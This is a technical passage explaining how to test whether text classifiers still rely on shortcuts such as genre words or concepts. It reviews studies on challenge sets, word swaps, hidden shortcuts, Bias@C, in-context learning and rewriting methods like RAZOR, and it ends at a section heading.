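Average accuracy rises by only 0.8 points. This passes the first test and shows that the edits haven't ruined the training data with broken sentences or wrong labels. But it is almost no evidence about whether the shortcut is gone, because 800 of the 1,000 reviews fit the genre rule, and small losses on those 800 cancel most of the large gains on the other 200.

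In an extreme case from *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026), a network learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with four artificial marks, such as a border and a colour tint, each of which matched the label 95% of the time. Alavi grouped the test pictures by which marks pointed to the wrong label. The network was right on 99.2% of ordinary test pictures but on none in its worst group. After edits that broke the link between all four marks and the label, accuracy in the worst group was 70.9%.

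The second test therefore uses only reviews where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, which are the positive horror reviews and the negative romantic ones. Editing the training data raises accuracy on these from 55% to 83%. On the site for horror enthusiasts, where 80 of 100 horror reviews are positive, the classifier trained on unedited data would get about 59% of the horror reviews right, and the one trained on edited data about 85%.

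Such reviews are scarce by definition. A test set made from a tenth of the original 200 reviews would contain two positive horror reviews. Even with 100 of them, a score of 84% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. A developer can write more of these reviews to form what is called a challenge set.

The test also needs examples of every label, since a classifier can become more accurate on one label just by choosing it more often. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a classifier on PAWS, a challenge set of sentence pairs that share many words but may differ in meaning. Their method raised accuracy on pairs with different meanings from 23.2% to 54.6%, but lowered it on pairs with the same meaning from 85.2% to 69.8%.

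### Swapping only the shortcut word

For the third test, the developer swaps "horror" and "romantic" in every test review and counts how many predictions change. Before editing, the classifier gets 96% of negative reviews right when they contain "horror" and 60% when they contain "romantic". If the genre word alone causes that difference, the swap should change about 36% of predictions on negative reviews. The same reasoning gives 46% on positive reviews and 41% overall, compared with 7% overall after editing.

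A low rate shows that the classifier rarely depends on that word alone, but not that it has learned to judge opinions. Suppose the classifier has switched from the genre rule to the rule that "ghost" means negative. The swap then changes no predictions. In the original collection, 8 of the 20 positive horror reviews don't mention ghosts, so accuracy on those 20 reviews rises from 0% under the genre rule to 40% under the ghost rule. The second test therefore shows progress and the third a perfect result, even though the classifier still relies on a shortcut.

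The swap can also miss a shortcut that the classifier still uses. Suppose a classifier adds up scores and labels a review positive if the total is above zero. The opinions in a favourable review contribute +2, while "horror" and "ghost" contribute −2.5 each, for a total of −3. Replacing either word with a neutral one raises the total to −0.5, which is still negative, so the label doesn't change. Replacing both raises it to +2, and the label changes to positive.

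Alavi observed this with eight artificial marks in the pictures. Counting changed predictions detected no shortcut in three of five runs, because when an edit changed one mark, the others were enough to keep the prediction the same. Measuring the change in the network's score detected all eight. Developers should therefore record whether the label changes and also how far the predicted probability moves, as Ravuru and Srivastava did.

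However, the prediction should sometimes change, because changing a suspected shortcut word can also change the correct label, as Joshi and colleagues found with "not". Swapping a single word is also a weak test of whether a model relies on the idea of horror. Zhou and colleagues' Bias@C measure addresses that kind of reliance.

The swap test can also give a limit on the error rate. If e is the error rate on ordinary texts, c the share of predictions that change after a swap, and d the share of swaps that accidentally altered the correct label, then Alavi shows that the error rate on correctly swapped texts is at most

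e + c/(1 − d),

plus a margin for sampling error. In the invented example, e is 11.4% and c is 7%. If people check a sample of the swaps and find that at most 10% are faulty, the limit is about 19%. It assumes that the texts with valid swaps are typical of ordinary ones, and it does not cover any shortcut that the swaps leave alone.

### Other data and an equal-sized baseline

The fourth test runs the classifier on data from another source. A high score shows that what the classifier learned is useful outside the original collection. The test can also expose a shortcut that nobody has listed, but only if that shortcut gives wrong answers in the new data. Reviews of kitchen products seldom mention horror films, so a classifier could score well on them and still label every horror film review negative. A low score doesn't prove that a shortcut remains, because unfamiliar vocabulary can also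 cause errors.

For the fifth test, the developer trains another classifier on the same number of unedited examples and repeats the first four tests. If the edited data still give better results, the larger quantity of text can't explain the gain. This test matters because in Huang, Liu and Bowman's comparison on MNLI, ordinary examples helped as much as rewrites did.

A further baseline with unselected edits shows whether knowing the shortcut helped. Alavi tested this on bird photographs in which the background and a watermark were shortcuts. Worst-group accuracy was 66.5% without edits, 76.3% with random edits, and 98.2% with edits aimed at the two shortcuts. In NLI, however, selecting edits was no better than using them all. Training on all 12 available kinds of rewrite gave 64.7% on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap, compared with 62.8% for the best selection and 59.0% without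 edits. Neither baseline can reveal a shortcut that the other four tests miss.

### A hidden shortcut takes over

Real datasets contain an unknown number of shortcuts, so it is hard to tell whether a classifier has swapped one for another. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six datasets whose shortcuts they controlled. Each example was a pair of texts or number sequences with one of two labels.

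Three of the tasks used sequences of ten numbers. The classifier had to decide whether the first number of one sequence was greater than that of the other, whether its first five numbers had a greater sum, or whether the sum of the first five in either sequence was divisible by 7, 11 or 13. The other three used English sentences and required the classifier to tell synonyms from antonyms, evaluate statements containing "and" and "or", or work out whom a pronoun referred to.

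They planted two shortcuts in every dataset. The known one was a particular word or number that went with a label. In the synonym task, for example, "like" went with entailment and "love" with non-entailment. The hidden one was a match between the two texts, such as the same opening phrase in both. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way and with three methods that received information about the known shortcut only:

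- *Reweighting* gives less weight to training examples that the known shortcut classifies correctly.
- *Product of experts* combines BERT's predictions with those of the shortcut during training, so BERT gains little by learning the shortcut again.
- *Confidence regularisation* trains BERT to be less certain about examples that the shortcut makes easy.

The table shows how often BERT's prediction agreed with each shortcut. A value of 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence, and 1 means BERT always followed it.

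| Task | Known, ordinary training | Hidden, ordinary training | Hidden, reweighting | Hidden, product of experts | Hidden, confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Greater sum | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Divisibility | 0.98 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "And" and "or" | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
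| Pronouns | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

On all six tasks, reweighting and product of experts reduced agreement with the known shortcut to between 0.47 and 0.50 but increased reliance on the hidden shortcut. On three of the tasks, BERT followed the hidden shortcut almost without exception. A developer who tested only the known shortcut would miss this and conclude that the problem was solved. Ravichander and colleagues write that removing the known shortcut consistently increased reliance on the hidden one, but under confidence regularisation that reliance fell on three tasks.

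Accuracy on examples with neither shortcut hardly improved. The largest gain was 2.5 points, from product of experts on synonyms. On divisibility and pronouns, BERT stayed close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

A second experiment left out the hidden shortcut. On the first-number task, reweighting raised accuracy on examples without the shortcut from 86.7% to 95.5%, so removing a shortcut can help a classifier learn a task it is capable of learning. On divisibility and pronouns, accuracy stayed near 50% with all three methods. A classifier that guesses at random doesn't depend on any shortcut word, so it would pass a swap test based on average scores despite being useless.

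Ravichander and colleagues repeated the first experiment on the English tasks with DeBERTa-large, a stronger network, and found largely similar behaviour. However, the datasets are artificial, and the three methods change the training procedure rather than the text. Filtering, which deletes the examples that fit the known shortcut, was the closest they came to editing data. On the synonym task, as they added more wrong labels, filtering led to more reliance on the hidden shortcut than any other method.

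The result is most relevant to edits that target a named shortcut, since these leave other shortcuts intact. Label-flipping edits should be less vulnerable, because they also weaken shortcuts in the text the editor leaves unchanged.

### Removing one of several shortcuts

Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy in some groups without increasing the classifier's reliance on the remaining shortcuts. Suppose the opinions in a favourable horror review add 2 to a classifier's score, the word "horror" subtracts 3, and a popular actor's name adds 1.5. The total is +0.5, so the classifier correctly labels the review positive. If edits remove the influence of actors' names, which had partly offset the effect of "horror", the total falls to −1 and the classifier gets the review wrong.

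Alavi proves that in a simple linear model this can reduce accuracy in some groups, but never in the worst one. In the example, the score of a favourable horror review with an unpopular actor goes from −4.5 + 2 = −2.5 to −1, which is still wrong but less so. The bird photographs showed the same pattern. Editing only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading, but raised it from 66.5% to 93.4% in the worst group. The proof assumes that the shortcuts are independent once the label is fixed, but "horror" and "ghost" are not.

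Zhao and colleagues distinguish strong shortcuts, which a network relies on heavily, from weak ones. They trained networks on pictures in which the background, a watermark or both predicted the label. On test pictures where these cues no longer predicted the label, the network trained with predictive backgrounds did worst, the one trained with predictive watermarks did best, and the one trained with both fell in between. Removing only the watermarks from the training set that had both would therefore have made the results worse. They warn that a developer who doesn't know which shortcuts are strong may remove a weak one and increase the network's reliance on a strong one.

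Their own method doesn't require knowing the shortcuts. It trains one network with an extra penalty for confident mistakes, then trains a second to imitate it while randomly hiding 10% to 20% of the positions the second attends to. Accuracy on HANS rose from 61.5% to 70.7%, with little change on ordinary MNLI data. But HANS and PAWS both test word overlap, so only the picture experiments test the method on several different shortcuts.

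### Training on biased data to make the test harder

In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) object to evaluating classifiers on data after an attempt to remove its shortcuts. They argue that some shortcuts will remain, and that their subtlety makes it hard to measure whether a classifier uses them. For research, they propose training on examples that fit the shortcuts and testing on examples that contradict them, so that a classifier can score well only if it has learned something other than the shortcuts.

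Three alternative methods automatically divide a dataset to create a test set meant to contain examples that contradict a shortcut. The first treats the examples that a classifier finds hardest during training as those that contradict a shortcut. The second does the same with a classifier that sees only part of the input, such as the hypothesis without the premise. The third groups examples that a trained network represents similarly and selects those whose label is in the minority in their group. If most of the reviews in a group were negative horror reviews, a positive review in that group would go into the test set, even if nobody had considered genre as a possible shortcut.

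The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy on MNLI, mostly for the grouping method. The ordinary score after biased training is an average over all three methods.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Test against the shortcuts | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training set | 90.4% | 71.9% | 56.5% |
| Random 79% | 90.3% | 71.9% | 55.7% |
| Biased 79% | 88.4% | 50.5% | 2.9% |

The random subset shows that having less training data didn't cause the drop. Classifiers trained on the two subsets score almost the same on the ordinary test, although the one trained on the biased subset gets almost every non-entailment pair in HANS wrong.

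Putting 20% of the removed examples back into the training data recovered about half of the lost accuracy on the test against the shortcuts. Putting back 70% still didn't recover all of it. Two existing remedies, applied to the biased training set, raised the 50.5% score by less than a percentage point. Reif and Schwartz take this as a reason to develop better training methods as well as better data. They didn't test text editing, but a developer could edit the biased set and measure how much of the lost accuracy that recovers.

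This arrangement needs no list of shortcuts, but its results are less specific than those from a challenge set. An example that is hard for a classifier may contradict a shortcut, or it may just be difficult or have the wrong label. The method also needs a lot of data, because the new test sets contained only 13% to 21% of the original test examples.

### Testing for a shortcut nobody has thought of

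Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that he could not answer when the face was out of sight. Hiding the face works like a challenge set for one shortcut, which someone has to suspect before they can test for it.

The same is true of a text classifier. A developer has to think of genre before collecting positive horror reviews, and of the word "ghost" before swapping it. If the developer uses the same word list for the edit and the test, both will miss any word that isn't on it. Label flipping doesn't require a list during editing, but the developer still has to name a particular shortcut to confirm that it is gone. More data from the original source won't settle the matter because, as Alavi notes, two causal accounts can fit the same data and disagree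 about which feature will remain reliable.

An out-of-distribution test seems able to detect reliance on a shortcut without anyone having to name the shortcut first. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) checked how well such tests work in question answering, where a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They ranked models trained on the SQuAD dataset by accuracy on each of five other datasets, and by reliance on five known shortcuts, such as choosing an answer close to words from the question. They measured reliance by comparing accuracy on questions that a shortcut could solve with accuracy on those it couldn't.

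Agreement between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is none, was 0.75 for NewsQA but 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions. For TriviaQA, the best of the five, the paper gives both 0.81 and 0.87. SQuAD's own ordinary test data scored 0.70, so SearchQA and NaturalQuestions, both out-of-distribution tests, were much worse guides than the test they were supposed to improve on. Choosing the best model by its score on NaturalQuestions, or even on NewsQA, could lead to one that relied 23% more on the shortcuts.

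One reason is that datasets from different sources can share shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large separately on each dataset, the models trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on SQuAD's shortcuts about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. Relying on a shared shortcut can raise a model's out-of-distribution score, even though the test is meant to expose that reliance. Shared shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, because TriviaQA was also the dataset that best revealed reliance on shortcuts.

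A developer is more likely to detect a remaining shortcut if they test on several sources, look at each score separately, and include sources where the suspected links are unlikely to hold, such as the horror enthusiasts' site. Choosing those sources again draws on knowledge of the task. Štefánik and colleagues could tell the good test sets from the bad ones only because earlier research had identified the five shortcuts.

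## Shortcuts that are concepts rather than words

A developer can test whether a classifier relies on "horror" by swapping the word, but no single swap works if the classifier associates food in general with praise. In the earlier example from Zhou and colleagues, a classifier learned this association from praise for burgers and salsa, and so misjudged a complaint about a "Thai steak".

### How a classifier gets from burgers to steak

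Words with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them in a network. Suppose one of those numbers is high for food words, such as 0.9 for "burger" and 0.8 for "salsa". If most reviews containing these words are positive, training may give that number a weight of +2 towards the positive label. "Steak", with a value of 0.85, then adds 1.7 to the score, even though no training review contained it. A pretrained network can make this mistake because it has already learned an embedding for "steak" from other text, whereas a classifier that only counts words has no learned weight for a word missing from its training reviews.

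To see whether words for one concept do have similar embeddings, Zhou and colleagues studied Amazon shoe reviews that mention size, color or style. They picked each concept's ten most closely associated words by pointwise mutual information,

PMI(t, c) = log [p(t, c) / (p(t) p(c))],

where p(t) is the share of texts containing the word t, p(c) the share mentioning the concept c, and p(t, c) the share with both. The words for size included "small", "sizing" and the shoe size "9m". Zhou and colleagues took the embeddings of these words from DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, after training it on the reviews. The words formed four small clusters, each belonging to a single concept. This fits the explanation, but the test covered fewer than 30 words and doesn't show that the classifier used the similarity to choose a label.

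### Measuring reliance on a concept

To measure how much a model relies on the concept of food, a developer needs to know which test reviews mention food. Only CeBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, came with concept labels written by people. For the other datasets, Zhou and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list the concepts in each text, picked frequent ones that shouldn't affect the text's correct label, and had ChatGPT mark every text that mentioned them. They ran the marking twice and kept only the texts and labels on which both runs agreed. For "service" in CeBaB, ChatGPT matched the human labels 90.4% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with one another 92.9% of the time.

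Their measure, Bias@C, compares a classifier's accuracy on texts with and without the concept, separately for each correct label. Let Δᵢ be the accuracy on texts with label i that mention the concept, minus the accuracy on texts with label i that don't. With two labels, 1 for positive and 0 for negative,

Bias@C = Δ₁ − Δ₀.

The invented classifier from the previous section would illustrate a conceptual shortcut if its figures for the word "horror" applied to all reviews of horror films, whatever words they used.

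| Correct label | Horror reviews | Other reviews | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 50% | 96% | −46 |
| Negative | 96% | 60% | +36 |

Bias@C is −46 − 36 = −82. The minus sign means that the concept pushes predictions towards the negative label, and zero would mean that it doesn't push them towards either label. After editing, Bias@C is −6 − 8 = −14.

Comparing overall accuracy would hide most of this. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the unedited classifier gets 73% of the horror reviews right and 78% of the others, because its gains on one label offset its losses on the other. Zhou and colleagues found a real case in film reviews that mention music, where Bias@C was 12.07 points but accuracy with and without the concept differed by less than three points.

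For ratings from 0 to 4, the measure averages Δᵢ − Δⱼ over all pairs in which i is the higher rating. The middle term, Δ₂, cancels out of this average, so the measure would not detect a concept that only affected accuracy on reviews rated 2.

Bias@C also compares different texts, not two versions of the same text, so it can pick up differences unrelated to a learned shortcut. On BoolQ, the yes/no question dataset, Llama 2 scored −9.72 for questions about countries after ordinary training. It scored −9.67 when every such training question had the answer "no", and −10.18 when the answers were balanced. Most of that bias probably comes from pretraining or from the test questions.

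### Training on skewed data

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 concepts in the shoe reviews, CeBaB, IMDb and Yelp. In ten of the 12 cases, texts that mentioned the concept were mostly positive. To strengthen the link between concept and label, they removed the texts that mentioned a concept but had the less common kind of label. For example, in the version of CeBaB skewed for "food", every review that mentions food is positive. The table gives Bias@C for DistilBERT and for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The last row averages the absolute values so that positive and negative biases don't cancel.

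| Concept | Reviews kept | DistilBERT, original | DistilBERT, skewed | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, CeBaB | Positive | −0.71 | 14.94 | 3.04 | 3.67 |
| Service, CeBaB | Positive | −0.34 | 13.06 | −3.44 | 3.12 |
| Color, shoes | Positive | 1.38 | 14.99 | 3.87 | 7.93 |
| Size, shoes | Negative | 2.11 | −3.77 | −1.46 | −7.69 |
| Music, IMDb | Positive | 12.07 | 8.25 | 5.35 | 6.65 |
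| Mean of all 12 | | 3.5 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

DistilBERT had almost no bias on "food" in CeBaB until the training data linked food with praise. The bias usually moved in the direction of the added imbalance, including for "size", where the remaining reviews were negative. But for "music", the skewed data reduced a bias that was already large. The biggest change was on BoolQ, where Bias@C for questions about history rose from 5.21 to 50.63 after DistilBERT trained on data in which the answer to every history question was "yes".

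Llama 2 changed much less, from 0.82 to 2.73 on the same history questions. Its size may not be the only reason, because Zhou and colleagues trained all of DistilBERT's weights but only a small number of added weights for Llama 2.

The skewed data also lowered accuracy. On CeBaB reviews that mention food, DistilBERT fell from 74.1% to 58.1% and Llama 2 from 75.6% to 65.1%, even though Llama 2's bias hardly changed. The filter had removed every negative review about food and made the training set smaller, so the shortcut can't account for the whole loss.

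### Planting synonyms, categories and styles

Real concepts bring other differences with them, which makes it hard to isolate their effect. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted shortcuts of several kinds in existing datasets and controlled how strongly each one predicted the label:

- *Single word.* They inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones.
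- *Synonyms.* They did the same with 15 interchangeable phrases, including "to be honest" and "frankly speaking".
- *Category.* They began each review with a sentence saying where the reviewer wrote it. High ratings usually came with a country and low ratings with a city. The test reviews named countries and cities that did not occur in training.
- *Style.* Llama 2 70B rewrote the texts in formal or casual language, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and one style of each pair went with higher ratings.

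They planted two more shortcuts in beer reviews, where the task was to predict the rating for palate, or how the beer feels in the mouth. In one version, highly rated palate reviews usually came with a passage about aroma and low-rated ones with a passage about appearance, whatever those passages said. In the other, every palate review came with an aroma review with the same rating, so praise for the aroma predicted a high palate rating.

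They tested each classifier on data with the same link as in training and on data that broke or reversed that link. The table shows how many points macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) fell from the first test to the second. The first five rows are for a dataset in which the classifier identifies one of four emotional states.

| Planted shortcut | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
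|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 48.1 | 32.0 | 11.0 | 22.9 |
| Synonyms | 33.7 | 8.4 | 2.3 | 19.1 |
| Category with unseen members | 42.7 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Formal or casual style | 49.1 | 35.9 | 35.6 | 31.5 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway | 45.1 | 31.3 | 34.0 | 36.7 |
| Mention of aroma (beer) | 12.8 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Matching opinion of aroma (beer) | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

BERT relied on all of these shortcuts. The category result is closest to the "Thai steak" example, because BERT applied a rule about countries to countries it had not seen in training. The category and the mere mention of aroma had almost no effect on the Llama models, but writing style hurt their performance badly, and Llama 3 also relied on the opinion expressed about the aroma. Newer or larger models were not consistently less affected by shortcuts. On Yelp, the shortcut based on formal and casual style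 lowered Llama 3's score by 25 points, compared with three for Llama 2 7B.

Scores for individual words can make such a shortcut look weak. On Yelp, an attribution method applied to BERT gave "honestly" an average score of 1.58 towards the top rating and country names only 0.19. Yet reversing the country rule lowered BERT's score by 33 points, slightly more than the 31 points lost when reversing the "honestly" rule. A developer who ranked words by attribution score might miss the countries.

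*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* also tested three methods designed to resist shortcuts, and none resisted every kind. One of them, A2R, bases its prediction on selected sentences. It lost less than half a point to the category shortcut on Yelp, probably because it could leave out the one sentence that named a place, but it lost 32 and 36 points to the two style shortcuts, which affect every sentence.

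### Shortcuts picked up from a prompt

Through in-context learning, a large language model can also learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, found that models exploit shortcuts in such examples, and that larger models were more likely to do so.

*Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning*, a survey by Song, Li and colleagues (2024), reports the same effect of model size in several other studies. One explanation it cites is that larger models are better at learning new rules from examples, including misleading ones. The survey distinguishes shortcuts learned from the prompt from preferences the model already had, such as a tendency to choose certain labels whatever the examples show.

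Zhou and colleagues tested conceptual shortcuts in GPT-3.5 prompts, each containing eight labelled texts. In a biased prompt, the four texts with the concept had one kind of label and the four without it had the other. In a balanced prompt, each group had equal numbers of both kinds. The biased prompts raised Bias@C for "food" in CeBaB from 0.66 to 3.24 and moved "size" in the shoe reviews from 0.95 to −2.64, but across the 12 concepts the average absolute value rose only from 3.6 to 4.4. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a few examples aren't enough to form a strong shortcut. Balancing the examples didn't remove the bias, which was still 11.58 for "style" in the shoe reviews, so much of it must have had another source.

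No one seems to have published the same test on a leading model from 2025 or 2026. The nearest evidence is from *When Context Misleads*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a false theory in a subject such as physics or history, along with several examples that followed it. They hinted in the prompt that the theory was only someone's personal view or an unsupported revision, then asked a question to which the theory and the facts gave different answers. Among responses that matched one of those two answers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the factual one 55.1% of the time, Kimi K3 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 13.6%.

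Larger models didn't do better here either. From the smallest Qwen3 model tested (0.6 billion parameters) to the largest (14 billion), the score on a general test of in-context learning rose from 44.9% to 72.3%, but the share of factual answers fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Removing the examples raised that share by about 30 percentage points on average, while removing the statement of the theory raised it by 7.5, so the models were mainly following the examples.

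This test is harsher than a biased set of reviews because every example supports the false rule and nothing in the prompt indicates that the rule is false. It shows that current models readily adopt a misleading rule from a prompt, but it doesn't show that they would link food with praise after seeing four favourable restaurant reviews.

### Masking words or balancing the concept

Zhou and colleagues compared three ways to weaken a conceptual shortcut by changing the training data:

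1. *Mask.* They replaced the ten words with the highest PMI for the concept with a placeholder.
2. *Discard.* They removed texts that mentioned the concept until its labels were balanced.
3. *Add.* They took texts that had the rarer label but did not mention the concept, and had ChatGPT write the concept into them without changing the label.

For example, ChatGPT added to a negative review of a zoo that the food options "consisted of a small cafe with limited choices", which produced a negative review that mentions food. The table shows the average absolute Bias@C for the treated concepts (eight for DistilBERT and ten for Llama 2) and DistilBERT's result for "color" in the shoe reviews.

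| Training data | DistilBERT, mean | Llama 2, mean | DistilBERT, "color" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.9 | 4.2 | 1.38 |
| Ten words masked | 4.4 | 3.0 | 5.94 |
| Texts discarded | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.54 |
| Texts added | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.06 |

For DistilBERT, masking removed about a tenth of the bias, while adding texts removed over 40%. Adding texts also raised average accuracy on reviews that mention the concept from 79.2% to 80.4%, whereas discarding texts lowered accuracy for about half of the concepts.

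The advantage over masking almost disappears for Llama 2, although Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern as similar. For music in film reviews, masking reduced Llama 2's bias from 5.35 to 2.68, while adding texts increased it to 8.01. The paper gives no margins of error, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

### Would a longer word list work?

Part of the problem with masking is that Zhou and colleagues chose the words by PMI, which can rank rare words too highly. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 shoe reviews mention color. "Taupe" occurs in ten reviews, all of which mention color, so its PMI is log(1/0.2), or 1.61 with natural logarithms. "Black" occurs in 1,000 reviews, 900 of which mention color, so its PMI is log(0.9/0.2), or 1.50. "Taupe" ranks higher, although masking it changes only ten reviews. Zhou and colleagues' actual list for "color" included "taupe", "camel",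 "champagne" and "greenish" but not "black" or "brown".

Masking might even strengthen the shortcut, because the placeholder can become a sign of the label, as it did when an editor masked "horror" but not "romantic". This could be why the bias for "color" rose from 1.38 to 5.94, though Zhou and colleagues don't investigate the cause.

A longer list chosen by frequency would catch "black" and "brown", and a developer could list every member of a closed category such as countries. Food is much harder to list. A list drawn from the training reviews would omit "Thai steak", but a classifier can still apply a rule to words missing from such a list, as BERT's mistakes with unseen countries show. The rest of the sentence can also reveal the topic. If a placeholder replaces "steak" in "The steak was overcooked", the review is still clearly about food.

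As the list grows, it also includes more words that are relevant to the correct label. The ten words for "style" already included "stylish", "comfort" and "frumpy", and the list for "size" included "small", though a shoe that runs small is a reasonable complaint. In the beer reviews with matching opinions, the shortcut consists of words that praise the aroma. A classifier needs many of the same words to recognise praise for the palate, so masking them would remove that evidence along with the shortcut.

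### Someone still has to name the concept

Adding texts doesn't require a word list, because ChatGPT can mention food in whatever way suits the review. But a developer has to tell it to write about food. Zhou and colleagues found candidates by counting the concepts that ChatGPT reported, then decided which ones should not affect the label. If the training data also link music with praise, balancing "food" won't remove that link unless the added texts happen to mention music. Label-flipping edits could weaken both links, since they leave the topic unchanged, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test them.

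In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) change the instructions that accompany the reviews in training, without editing the reviews themselves. They trained Llama 3 8B on CeBaB reviews in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4 and every other review had a lower one. Each review came with a list of the concepts it mentioned. In one version, they also added an instruction to every training prompt saying that reviews in the ambiance category had higher sentiment. The idea is that training puts less pressure on the model to learn the rule as a general habit when the prompt already supplies it. At test time, they left the instruction out and reversed the link between ambiance and ratings.

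The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy lost to the skewed data. Instructions that named food or shoe size rather than ambiance did much worse, so the benefit depended on naming the right concept. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the unwanted behaviour before training. It can also make the shortcut easier to trigger. When a test prompt told the model to rely on ambiance, it did so more than an ordinarily trained model.

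The same requirement appears in work on reward models, which score a language model's responses so that further training can favour the better ones. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) add a penalty that grows as the scores for texts with a concept differ more from the scores for texts without it. They report lower concept bias on Yelp, IMDb and Amazon reviews, but calculating the penalty requires sorting the texts by that concept first.

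*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can in principle separate genuine reasons for a rating from irrelevant ones without anyone naming the irrelevant ones. The proof uses ratings from several people and assumes that they all respond to every genuine reason but share no irrelevant preference. If one rater favours any review about food and another favours any review about music, their disagreement helps reveal both preferences. If every rater favours food, the method can't distinguish that preference from a genuine reason. The paper's experiments on real text used the easier version, in which the model receives a label for the concept.

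## Methods that work without a list of shortcut words

To balance the word "food" in restaurant reviews, someone must first suspect that it is a shortcut. UNMASK makes this easier by having a language model propose candidate words, but some methods need no candidates. They rely on an assumption about how shortcuts differ from genuine evidence, so they can miss a shortcut that doesn't fit it.

### Evening out the rarity and position of words

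In *RAZOR*, Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2024) reason that a classifier can't exploit surface differences between texts with different labels if there are none. Their program finds the texts that look least like those with another label, and a language model rewrites them without changing their labels.

To compare texts, the program first gives each word a weight, known as TF-IDF, which is high for a word that is frequent in the text but rare in the collection. For a word t in a text d,

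S(t, d) = (n(t, d) / |d|) · log(N / N_t),

where n(t, d) is how often the word occurs in the text, |d| is the text's length, N is the number of texts in the collection and N_t the number that contain the word. The program then multiplies the weight by τ(j), a fixed list of sines and cosines that encodes the word's position j, and combines the results:

g(d) = Σ_j S(t_j, d) · τ(j) / (|d| − 1).

The text's *shortcut score* is

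γ(d) = 1 − average of cos(g(d), g(d′)),

where the average covers every text d′ with a different label, and the cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Suppose a negative review has a cosine of 0.9 with one positive review and 0.5 with another. Its score against those two is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

GPT-3.5-Turbo writes several new versions of each of the highest-scoring texts, and a separate session of the same model checks that the label is still correct. The version with the lowest score replaces the original, so the collection stays the same size. A version with cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 would score 0.15 and could replace the review above. The program then rescores all the texts and repeats these steps until texts with different labels are as similar as it can make them.

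Yang and colleagues tested this on FEVER, a fact-verification collection that pairs claims with evidence from Wikipedia. Claims with a negation are usually false in FEVER, so "not" is a shortcut. Suppose a film came out in 2013, according to the evidence. The claim "The film did not come out in 2013" is false, and it could be rewritten as "The film came out in 2009", which is also false but contains no "not".

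The table gives F1 scores on FEVER's ordinary test and on an adversarial test designed so that FEVER's shortcuts fail. CrossAug, an earlier method, adds altered claims and altered evidence to the training data.

| Training data | BERT, ordinary | BERT, adversarial | RoBERTa, ordinary | RoBERTa, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.7 | 69.8 | 88.9 | 73.1 |
| CrossAug | 89.4 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 72.0 |
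| RAZOR, rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 88.4 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 76.1 |
| RAZOR, rewritten by Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 69.6 | 89.1 | 73.8 |

CrossAug scored highest on the ordinary test but did worse than training on unedited data on the adversarial one. RAZOR improved both scores when GPT-3.5 did the rewriting. When the smaller Llama model did it, the adversarial F1 score hardly changed, so RAZOR depends heavily on the quality of the rewrites.

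The paper's abstract gives the F1 gain as 3.5% on FEVER and 6.5% on MNLI and SNLI. The FEVER figure is close to the average gain over unedited data on the adversarial test, which is 3.5 points. The 6.5% figure doesn't match any result in the paper's table for MNLI and SNLI. That table compares RAZOR only with training on unedited data. With GPT-3.5's rewrites, the F1 gain averages 1.8 points over three classifiers and four combinations of training and test data, and the largest gain is 5.1 points, for BERT trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI.

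In a sample of 500 rewritten claims, the words "no" and "not" appeared 36% to 40% less often, although the program had received no information about negation. Classifiers trained on the sample gained two to three points on the adversarial test. Rewriting also made the claims' wording more similar to that test's, raising their BLEU score, a measure of overlapping word sequences, from 11.0 to 22.4. Yang and colleagues take this similarity as a sign of less bias, but training text that resembles the test could raise accuracy for other reasons too.

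### What the score can't see, and what it might damage

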